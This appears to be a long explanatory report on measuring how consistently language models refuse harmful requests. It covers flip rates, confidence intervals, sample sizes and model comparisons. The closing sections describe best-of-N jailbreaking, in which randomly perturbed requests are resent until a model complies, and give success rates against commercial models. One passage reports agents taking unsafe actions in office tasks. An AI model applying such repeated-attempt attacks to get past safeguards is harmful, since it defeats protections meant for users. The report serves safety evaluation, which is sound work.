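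A single refusal disproves little, because hardly anyone claims that a model always complies. It can disprove a claim that a jailbreak works every time. But a developer who changes a model to fix a harmful reply, tries the prompt once more and gets a refusal has not shown that the fix works. If the model already refused the prompt half the time before the change, there was an even chance of a refusal even if the change did nothing.

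## How often does a model change its decision on the same harmful request?

How misleading single-sample tests are depends on how many prompts produce failures on some attempts but not others. Testers can find that out only by sending the same prompts repeatedly.

### Twenty replies to each of 876 requests

Larsen did this with 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, after removing duplicates. The requests had none of the extra text that attackers add to get past a model's training. The four models were small and open, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 replies. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku graded every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A request flipped if its replies did not all get the same label.

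| Model | Replies that were refusals | Requests that flipped, all 20 replies | Flipped, five replies at T = 0 | Flipped, five replies at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Average | 82.9% | 24.9% | 7.8% | 19.4% |

A high refusal rate did not mean consistent refusals. Qwen 3 8B refused the most and also changed its decision on the most requests, while Gemma refused the least and changed its decision on the fewest. More than half of the average rise in changed decisions with temperature came between 0 and 0.3, so a tester who lowers the temperature only to 0.3 still gets most of the variation.

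The flip rate at temperature 0 is higher than the rate of about 0.16% that Kadadekar found for batching, but the two aren't directly comparable. Kadadekar compared pairs of runs, while Larsen counted any disagreement among five, and some of those disagreements arose because the grader labelled identical replies differently. Models also vary a lot in how often greedy decoding repeats itself. Llama gave exactly the same text with all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, compared with 17.6% for Qwen 2.5. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a 2026 paper on requests written in encoded form, found a rate between those of the two studies, with 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changing between greedy runs. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the totals barely moved.

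Copyright requests were the least stable. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 80% of its replies got the most common label. By this standard, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests, 20% of the misinformation requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Almost half of the replies to copyright requests complied. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful, and reproducing a song lyric is much less obviously harmful than helping someone hurt themselves.

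The pattern is plausible, but the exact percentages are doubtful. The copyright, hacking and misinformation figures imply about 132 unstable requests, while the highest total for any single model is about 125. The category figures may combine several models, so that some of the "instability" is really differences between models. They also depend on sorting requests by keyword. Even so, a list with many copyright requests will probably produce more changed decisions than a list about weapons, so the 24.9% average is probably a poor estimate for weapons requests.

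### What a flip rate leaves out

A label can change without any harmful reply. If a model refuses outright once and the next time refuses but adds some general background, the label may change from refusal to partial compliance. Larsen recalculated the average flip rate with two labels instead of three. It fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. By the second count, about one request in nine sometimes got a full answer and sometimes did not.

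A flip rate also misses the worst failures, where the model complies every time. The study has 3,504 combinations of a model and a request, and 454 of them produced at least one fully compliant reply. The flip rate of 11.4% amounts to about 400 combinations, so in roughly 55 others the model must have complied all 20 times. Those count as stable, just like requests that the model always refuses.

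How often a model appears to change its decision also depends on the number of replies sampled. With two labels and a failure rate of θ, the chance that n replies do not all get the same label is 1 − θⁿ − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

| Failure rate θ | Chance of a flip in 5 replies | In 20 replies | In 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 87.8% | nearly 100% |
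| 50% | 93.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A study that draws more replies per request will therefore report more flips from the same model, so the 24.9% flip rate over 20 replies is not comparable with the 19.4% over five.

If a model refuses most requests nearly every time, any compliance lowers a request's stability score, so requests with more compliant replies would score as less stable whatever the reason for the compliance. Larsen found this correlation within each model, but took it as a sign that models waver on borderline requests.

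### Agreeing with the majority

To work out how many replies a tester needs, Larsen treated the majority label over all the replies to a request as correct and checked how often a smaller sample gave the same label. This part of the study tested only Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the grader. At temperature 0, one reply matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, one reply matched it 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three replies matched it 94.8% of the time. When Larsen pooled replies from all four temperatures, one reply matched the majority of 20 on 92.5% of requests, and a sample of ten matched it on 97.8%.

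Based on these numbers, Larsen recommended at least three replies per prompt in December 2025. The abstract of the October 2026 revision instead recommends one reply at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when mixing temperatures, though the revision's conclusion still gives the old minimum of three. The new advice is better because three replies are more than needed at temperature 0 and too few at temperature 1. But the advice to take more replies at higher temperatures has little support. Larsen writes that agreement above 97% with the majority of five replies requires all five at temperatures 0.7 and 1, but five replies match their own majority by definition.

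A bigger problem is that agreement with a majority does not measure the failure rate. A model that complied with every harmful request would agree with its majority 100% of the time. Or suppose a model gives a harmful reply to each request 10% of the time. The chance that at least three of five replies are harmful is below 1%, so the majority label is almost always "safe". A single reply would match the majority of five about 90.2% of the time, almost exactly Llama's figure at temperature 1. Llama did not behave like this, because it would then have flipped on about 41% of requests instead of 23.6%, but the agreement figure alone can't rule it out.

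A majority label shows what a model usually does with a request, but for safety the minority replies are often the ones that matter. Testers who record the count for each request (two harmful replies out of 20, say) keep the information that the label leaves out, and can still work out the majority later.

### A hundred replies per prompt

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used fewer prompts and far more replies. The method, APST, borrows from engineering tests that put parts under stress so that faults show up sooner. It treats each reply as a separate trial and estimates how often a model fails. Broadwater tested GPT-4o and three open models on 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories.

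Broadwater first imitated an ordinary benchmark by collecting three replies per prompt at temperature 0. Safe replies scored 1, harmful or incoherent ones 0, and those that neither clearly refused nor gave harmful content 0.5. Broadwater then collected more replies to the same prompts, with 100 per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The table shows the results at temperature 0 for the two models Broadwater compares most closely, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma 3N E4B.

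| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 3 replies per prompt | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Failures among 100 replies per prompt | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| of which harmful | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| of which no clear refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| of which incoherent | 6.1% | 0% |

Two models that looked nearly identical on the benchmark had failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.5. That factor depends heavily on what counts as a failure. It is 4.2 when only harmful replies count and 11.4 when missing refusals count but incoherent replies don't. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent replies, which pose little danger.

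Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can substantially understate risk. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because using three replies per prompt instead of 100 makes the estimated average failure rate noisier but not systematically lower. Applying the benchmark's half-point scoring to the labels from the 100-reply test gives scores of about 0.92 and 0.88, well below the benchmark's 0.989 and 0.978. Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps in both models, so the two stages probably graded replies differently.

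Extra replies reveal which prompts can fail at all. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the 100-reply test, as expected when each prompt has 100 chances to fail instead of three. The averages do not show how the failures were spread among the prompts.

Failure rates changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.8 for three of the models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS. A higher temperature can therefore make a model's decisions less consistent, as it did in Larsen's tests, without making harmful replies more common.

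### Larger commercial models

The models in these two studies are mostly small, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models change their decisions as often. The evidence on commercial models is more scattered.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) sent 19 models 15 biology requests that any well-trained model should refuse, five times each at temperature 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times, including four Claude models and GPT-5.5, and three others refused only once. The published totals are per model, but a model that never changed its decision on any request would have a number of refusals divisible by five. This is not true of 11 of the 12 models without a perfect score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, refused 72 times. Those 11 models therefore each changed their decision on at least one request, unless the grader, which searched for refusal phrases, mislabelled some replies.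 All of the Claude refusals came from a filter on the provider's side, so those models' perfect scores show that the filter was consistent, but are little evidence of what the models would have written without it.

A larger test used requests that were not clearly harmful, mostly from collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous, plus some controversial ones. As groundwork for a study of persuasion, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took prompts that six commercial models had refused once and sent each prompt four more times at the providers' default settings. The share of prompts that got both refusals and answers was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the other three models between 9% and 11%.

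These shares depend on how one treats replies that the two graders disagreed about. Under the loosest rule, every model's share was between 21.8% and 34.5%, and Jordan advises against using the figures to rank the models. The figures also cover only prompts that a model had refused the first time. The test did not cover the more worrying case, in which a model first answers a harmful request that it would usually refuse.

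*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots rate pseudo-scientific claims, found that GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate a claim about genetics in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 in a later round. A drop of that size could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times through its website and never through the programming interface, so repeated sampling through only one route would not have shown that its decision depended on the route.

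### What carries over from tests of ability

Researchers at Princeton have the most systematic data on whether commercial models repeat their results, but nearly all of it concerns ability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft testing guidance from the US standards agency, draws on 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the study with 15 models. Each model attempted each web research or customer service task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

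The study scores the consistency of a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averages this over tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. With five runs, a task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average, so even a low score can slightly overstate a model's consistency. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in every model and little improvement over two years in which accuracy rose a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

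The reasoning behind the measure applies equally to refusals. Princeton University researchers point out that developers can target failures that recur on the same requests, but not failures that occur on different requests in each run. The scores don't carry over to refusals, because a long task gives an agent many points at which two runs can diverge, whereas a refusal often depends on the first few words. The study also excludes deliberate attacks and uses "safety" to mean how much damage an agent does when it breaks a rule, so it doesn't report how often models change their decisions on harmful requests.

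*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring safety and tests newer models. It gave agents 110 ordinary office tasks in which a careless step would do harm. One was to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance without putting the reason in a calendar the whole company could read. Each model tried each task five times. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts in 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 9.1%.

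If a task counts as safe when at least one of its five attempts is safe, DeepSeek overtakes Gemini, with 51.8% of tasks safe to Gemini's 46.4%. DeepSeek was safe on some attempts and unsafe on others in 47 of the 110 tasks, and Gemini in 25. Gemini was more predictable mainly because it was unsafe on all five attempts in more than half of the tasks. These rates are high partly because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed about two times out of three.

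## How many replies does it take to state a failure rate?

Five or twenty replies to a request are enough to show that a model's decisions vary, but they give only a rough idea of the failure rate θ. The number needed depends mostly on how low the rate is and whether the claim covers one prompt or a whole kind of request.

### Twenty replies to one prompt

If the replies to a prompt are independent and θ stays the same, the chance of getting exactly k harmful replies out of n is

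P(k) = C(n, k) · θᵏ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) counts the ways in which k of the n replies could be the harmful ones. Suppose a tester draws 20 replies and 3 are harmful. The obvious estimate of θ is 3/20, or 15%, and at that rate the result has a 24% chance. But it also has a 6% chance at θ = 5% and a 7% chance at θ = 30%, so the test does little to rule those rates out.

Introductory textbooks usually turn the observed share p = k/n into a 95% confidence interval with the formula

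p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the averages of many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve. For 3 harmful replies out of 20, the formula gives an interval from −0.6% to 30.6%, although a rate can't be negative. The table compares it with two better methods, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

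| Harmful replies out of 20 | Textbook interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 3 | −0.6% to 30.6% | 5.2% to 36.0% | 3.2% to 37.9% |
| 10 | 28.1% to 71.9% | 29.9% to 70.1% | 27.2% to 72.8% |

The textbook formula works badly near zero because it calculates the standard error from the observed share. If none of 20 replies is harmful, the share and the standard error are both zero, and the interval shrinks to a point, as if 20 refusals had proved that the model never fails. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calls the formula's behaviour "chaotic" and warns that the usual textbook advice about when the formula is safe to use cannot be trusted.

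Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated model tests with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 data points, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on average. The error is much larger at the low rates that matter for safety. If the true rate is 1% and the tester draws 100 replies, the interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such tests produce no harmful reply.

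The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed share. It keeps every θ that satisfies

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 · √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

The earlier intervals for single replies came from the exact method, Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues both recommend Wilson for small samples, since Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies Clopper–Pearson to repeated replies because it never contains the true rate less often than its stated confidence level. In the example with a 1% rate and 100 replies, Wilson contains the true rate 92% of the time and Clopper–Pearson 98%. For a claim that a failure rate lies below some limit, the guarantee seems worth a little extra width. In practice, the choice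 between the two methods matters much less than avoiding the textbook formula. A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior gives nearly the same interval for 3 out of 20, from 5.4% to 36.3%.

None of these methods gives a precise estimate from 20 replies. At low rates, precision depends mainly on how many harmful replies the tester has seen. With k harmful replies, the margin of error is very roughly 1.96/√k times the estimate, which is about half the estimate for 16 harmful replies and about a fifth for 100. Collecting 100 harmful replies takes about 1,000 attempts at a failure rate of 10%, and about 10,000 at 1%.

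### When no reply is harmful

Safety testers often find no harmful replies, in which case they can state only an upper limit on the failure rate. Nazeri and colleagues sampled replies to one prompt at two temperatures. They saw four harmful replies at temperature 1 but none at 0.7, so the lower end of their interval at 0.7 was zero.

The upper limit follows from a short calculation. If the failure rate is θ, the chance that n replies are all harmless is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

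θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n replies contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, a run with no failures would have less than a 5% chance. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, hence the name "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule for doctors in 1983. In one of their examples, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* repeats, none of 167 patients had a reaction, so the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations, and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

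| Replies, all harmless | 95% upper limit on θ | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

These limits are one-sided, with all of the 5% risk of error on the upper side. The two-sided intervals in the earlier table allow 2.5% on each side, so their upper limit for 20 harmless replies is a little higher. Larsen's suggested three to ten replies per prompt can establish little about a failure rate, as the first two rows show. Ten refusals in a row, for example, are consistent with a model that gives a harmful reply a quarter of the time.

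A tester can also calculate how often an unsafe model would pass, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability. StrongREJECT, a published set of harmful requests, has 313 prompts. If the tester draws one reply per prompt, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% will pass all of them 73.1% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes at least 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

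| True failure rate | 520 replies | 2,100 replies | 10,000 replies | 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The table shows Kaur's figures for the chance that a test finds no failures. Existing test sets work well for failures that happen about once in a hundred replies. At that rate, 299 clean replies are enough to keep the false-certification probability below 5%. If failures happen once in 10,000 replies, a tester would very likely get 520 clean replies in a row anyway. Plain counting becomes impractical for much rarer failures.

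The upper limit is easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later calculations. Suppose one model gave no harmful replies in 30 attempts and another gave 3 in 3,000. Their upper limits are about 9.5% and 0.26%, so ranking by upper limit would favour the second model. But the first limit is high only because there were so few attempts, and the first model may well be safer. *The Role of Informative Priors* recommends forming a prior from what is already known, which carries the risks described earlier, and then reporting the full range of uncertainty.

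### Replies to the same prompt are not separate evidence

Most safety claims are about many prompts, and a test that sends each one several times has two sources of variation. Some prompts are more likely than others to get a harmful reply, and each prompt's replies vary among themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, separates the two. Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from some large population, gets K replies to each and averages all the labels. With θᵢ as the failure rate of prompt i, the variance of that average is

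Variance = [Var(θᵢ) + E(θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)) / K] / n

Var(θᵢ) measures how much the failure rates differ between prompts. The other term is the average variance of a single reply, which is θ(1 − θ) for a prompt with failure rate θ. Extra replies per prompt shrink only the second term, while extra prompts shrink both because both are divided by n.

Miller works out a case in which the prompts' failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Taking two replies per prompt instead of one cuts the variance of the estimated average rate by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. No number of replies per prompt can cut it by more than two-thirds.

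How quickly repeats stop helping depends on the within-prompt correlation ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

ρ = Var(θᵢ) / [m(1 − m)]

Here m is the average failure rate. If every prompt has the same rate, ρ is 0 and each reply counts fully. If every prompt either always fails or never does, ρ is 1 and only one reply per prompt carries any information. In between, Miller's formula is equivalent to dividing the number of replies by the design effect, a standard correction in survey statistics that Kaur also uses:

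Effective number of replies = nK / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If 10 prompts get 20 replies each, and the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 200 replies carry about as much information as 19 independent ones.

Published data on ρ for refusals are scarce. The Beta distributions described earlier, which researchers fitted to 159 harmful requests, imply a correlation of 1/(a + b + 1), or about 0.28 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B. At those values, the 200 replies would be equivalent to about 31 and 92 independent ones, respectively. Those experiments reworded the request on every attempt, so the correlation for exact repeats could differ.

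A tester who pools all 200 replies as if they were independent will therefore report an interval that is too narrow. Suppose one prompt fails all 20 times, another fails 10 times and the other eight never fail. The overall failure rate is 15%, and the pooled standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Miller advises averaging the replies to each prompt first and calculating the standard error from those averages. In this example, that standard error is 10.7 points.

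The same problem arises when prompts come in families, such as ten rewordings of one request. For these cases, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of prompts in the same family:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two prompts in one family and s̄ is the overall average, so families whose members tend to fail together widen the interval. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one. Safety test sets also reuse templates and paraphrases. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, a test's effective sample size is about 29% of its number of prompts.

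Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller about small tests. In their simulations, ordinary standard errors, clustered standard errors and bootstrapping, which resamples the data, all gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few data points. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own rate worked at every sample size. Miller's approach is simple and should be adequate for hundreds of prompts with a fair number of failures. But it has the same trouble near zero as the textbook formula, and ten prompts are too few for it. In the example with two failing prompts, multiplying the standard error of 10.7 points by 1.96 again gives an interval that extends below zero.

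A published result can be ambiguous if it is unclear whether it counts prompts or replies. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report that Claude 2 gave a harmful result on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt, and the report does not give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640. If each of the four prompts had at least one harmful reply and the others had none, between 4 and 20 replies were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive replies, so they would probably care more about the rate per reply.

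### More prompts or more repeats?

The better choice depends on what the tester wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The report is about ability, but the same distinction applies to harmful replies.

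When a failure rate describes only a fixed list of prompts, differences between the prompts add no uncertainty. The uncertainty comes only from variation between replies to the same prompt, and the tester can reduce it as far as they like by collecting more replies. For a claim about a whole category of requests, the list is only a sample of what people might ask, so the number of prompts limits the precision.

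In the earlier example of 10 prompts with 20 replies each, if the average failure rate is 15% and the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the average is about 1.8 points for those ten prompts and about 8.2 points for the wider population. Doubling the replies to 40 per prompt lowers the first figure to 1.3 points but the second only to 8.1. Doubling the number of prompts instead lowers the second figure to 5.8.

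The gap is just as wide when all 200 replies are harmless. The average failure rate over those ten prompts is then below 1.5% with 95% confidence, even if some prompts fail more often than others. But if each prompt in the wider population either always fails or never does, the test amounts to ten trials with no failures, and at the same confidence level up to 26% of the population could be prompts that always fail.

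Using simple averages for both a fixed benchmark and the wider population of questions can also mislead. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, shows that the usual standard error makes intervals too wide for a fixed benchmark, because it includes differences between questions that do not matter there. Those intervals are valid for the wider population, and more replies per question narrow them. Some pairs of models differed clearly on the fixed benchmark but not in the estimate for the wider population.

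Keller and colleagues also tested generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. Across 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for the wider population but required more assumptions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of repeated runs that included the safety test SafetyBench, also used a generalized linear mixed model, with a separate term for each prompt. Mixed models usually assume that difficulties follow a bell curve, which may fit badly if an AI model refuses many requests every time and answers a few every time.

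Repeated replies are still useful for showing where the variation lies. In NIST's results, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about tables of penguin data and one about spotting invalid arguments. In the penguin task, answers to the same question were more consistent and the questions differed more in difficulty, so extra replies to the same question would add less there than in the task on arguments.

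For a fixed budget of 200 replies and a correlation of 0.5, the trade-off looks like this:

| Design | Effective number of replies, for the population average | Upper limit on one prompt's θ if all its replies are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 reply each | 200 | 95% |
| 50 prompts, 4 replies each | 80 | 53% |
| 20 prompts, 10 replies each | 36 | 26% |
| 10 prompts, 20 replies each | 19 | 14% |
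| 1 prompt, 200 replies | 2 | 1.5% |

One reply per prompt would always be best for estimating the population average if new prompts took no extra effort, but writing a good harmful request takes expert time, while another reply takes little beyond the grading. If a new prompt takes c times the resources of another reply, a formula from survey statistics gives the most efficient number of replies per prompt as √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With c = 10, that is about 3 replies at ρ = 0.5 and about 12 at ρ = 0.06. A small pilot with several replies per prompt is enough for a rough estimate of ρ.

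Repeats are essential when the claim is about individual prompts, such as that a model refuses every request on a list. The more prompts a tester checks, the more likely it is that at least one that can fail will show no failures by chance, so the rule of three needs a correction. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version. With M prompts and n replies to each, every prompt with no observed failures has a failure rate below ln(M/0.05)/n, with 95% confidence that this holds for all of them at once. For 100 prompts with 100 replies each, the limit is 7.6%, compared with 3% for a single prompt. Colombi and colleagues caution that M must include the prompts that failed, since leaving them out makes the limit too low.

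Lowering the temperature can reduce the variation between replies without collecting more of them, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In a toy test whose scores at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy decoding rounds every score to 0 or 1. This removes the variation between replies but triples the variance between questions, which repeats can't reduce.

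### Telling two models apart

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more replies than showing that a rate is low. The usual planning calculation sets two error rates in advance. The tester accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally safe models, and wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real difference of a given size. For independent replies, with failure rates a and b, the number needed from each model is

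n = 7.85 · [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the points on the bell curve that match those two error rates. This is a special case of Miller's sample-size formula. For harmful-reply rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 replies per model, which would include about 23 harmful replies from one model and 46 from the other.

Smaller tests often miss the difference. With 300 replies from each model, the power is only about 30%. With 100 from each, the safer model does no better than the other in about a quarter of tests.

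The number of replies needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. Detecting a drop from 10% to 5% takes about 430 replies per model, from 1% to 0.5% about 4,670, and from 0.1% to 0.05% about 47,000. Kaur points out that a test large enough to put a limit on one model's rate can still be too small to compare two models. At a failure rate of 1%, AdvBench's 520 prompts easily meet the false-certification standard but have only a 22.6% chance of detecting a halving. A developer who reports that a new model "halved" a harm on a test of that size is therefore relying on a comparison that usually can't detect such a change.

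Using the same prompts for both models often makes the comparison more precise. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and if both models struggle with the same ones, comparing them prompt by prompt cancels out much of that shared variation. In Miller's formula, this reduces the variance by 2 · Cov(θ of model A, θ of model B), where θ is a model's failure rate on a given prompt. If the models tend to fail on different prompts, the covariance can be negative, and pairing then makes the comparison less precise.

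Suppose two models fail at 2% and 4%, each has a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, and their prompt-level failure rates have a correlation of 0.8. A paired test with one reply per prompt needs about 710 prompts, against 1,140 replies per model without pairing. Random variation between replies limits the benefit of pairing, because two models with identical failure rates on a prompt can still get different labels on a single draw. With five replies per prompt from each model, the test needs about 250 prompts but uses about 1,260 replies per model, which is worthwhile when prompts are hard to obtain. In a similar example from Miller that measures ability, going from one answer per question to ten on a 198-question test reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

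The planning formula uses the same bell-curve approximation as the textbook interval, so it is only a rough guide when it predicts a handful of harmful replies. For small comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis, which can also give the probability that one model is worse. If model A gives 2 harmful replies out of 100 and model B gives 6 out of 100, then with flat priors there is about a 91% probability that B has the higher failure rate. The 95% interval for the difference still includes zero, so the tester has some reason to prefer A but can't rule out that B is as safe.

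## What happens to the failure rate when someone keeps trying?

Someone who wants a harmful answer may draw as many replies as a tester does when estimating the failure rate θ, because one harmful reply can be all they need. Repeated attempts don't change θ, but they raise the chance that at least one reply is harmful. That chance can become high even for a model that nearly always refuses.

### One request, many attempts

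Suppose someone sends the same request N times and starts a new conversation each time. As before, (1 − θ)ᴺ is the chance that N independent replies are all harmless, so the chance of at least one harmful reply is

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ

ASR stands for attack success rate. At θ = 1%, 100 attempts produce at least one harmful reply 63% of the time.

| Failure rate θ | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
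|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then levels off as it nears 100%. They need about 0.69/θ attempts for an even chance of success, which is 69 attempts at a 1% failure rate and about 690 at 0.1%. Cutting the failure rate per reply tenfold therefore makes the attacker need about ten times as many attempts. How much protection that gives depends on how hard the extra attempts are to make.

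### Why the average over many requests rises more slowly

A published ASR@N is usually the share of a list of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeded. Because the requests have different failure rates, this share rises more slowly with N than the formula predicts. The three imaginary lists below all have an average failure rate of 1%.

| List | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
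|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | nearly 100% |
| One request in 10 fails 10% of the time, the others never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in 100 always fails, the others never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Once a request has produced a harmful reply, further harmful replies to it add nothing to the count. If a few easy requests account for most of the harmful replies, extra attempts at those requests therefore add little. The chance of at least one harmful reply in N attempts, 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ, is a concave function of the per-attempt rate θ, so its average over requests with different rates is below its value at the average rate.

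The ranking of two attacks, or of two models, can therefore change with the number of attempts. Suppose one attack always works on 10% of requests and never on the rest, while another works 1% of the time on every request. The first leads by 10% to 1% on a single attempt, but the second overtakes it at the 11th. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, which fitted Beta distributions to 159 harmful requests, reports that of two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt was ahead by the 15th.

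### Ten thousand attempts per request

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), which tested the leading models of the time. The method sends a harmful request repeatedly, with small random changes to its form, until the model gives a harmful reply or the attempts run out. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench and checked by hand every reply that the automatic grader flagged, since false alarms accumulate over thousands of attempts. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

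Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply to one of 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once in plain wording. It gave a harmful reply to 41% of them within 100 varied attempts per request, and to 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% after 10,000 attempts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% on a single plain attempt to 50%.

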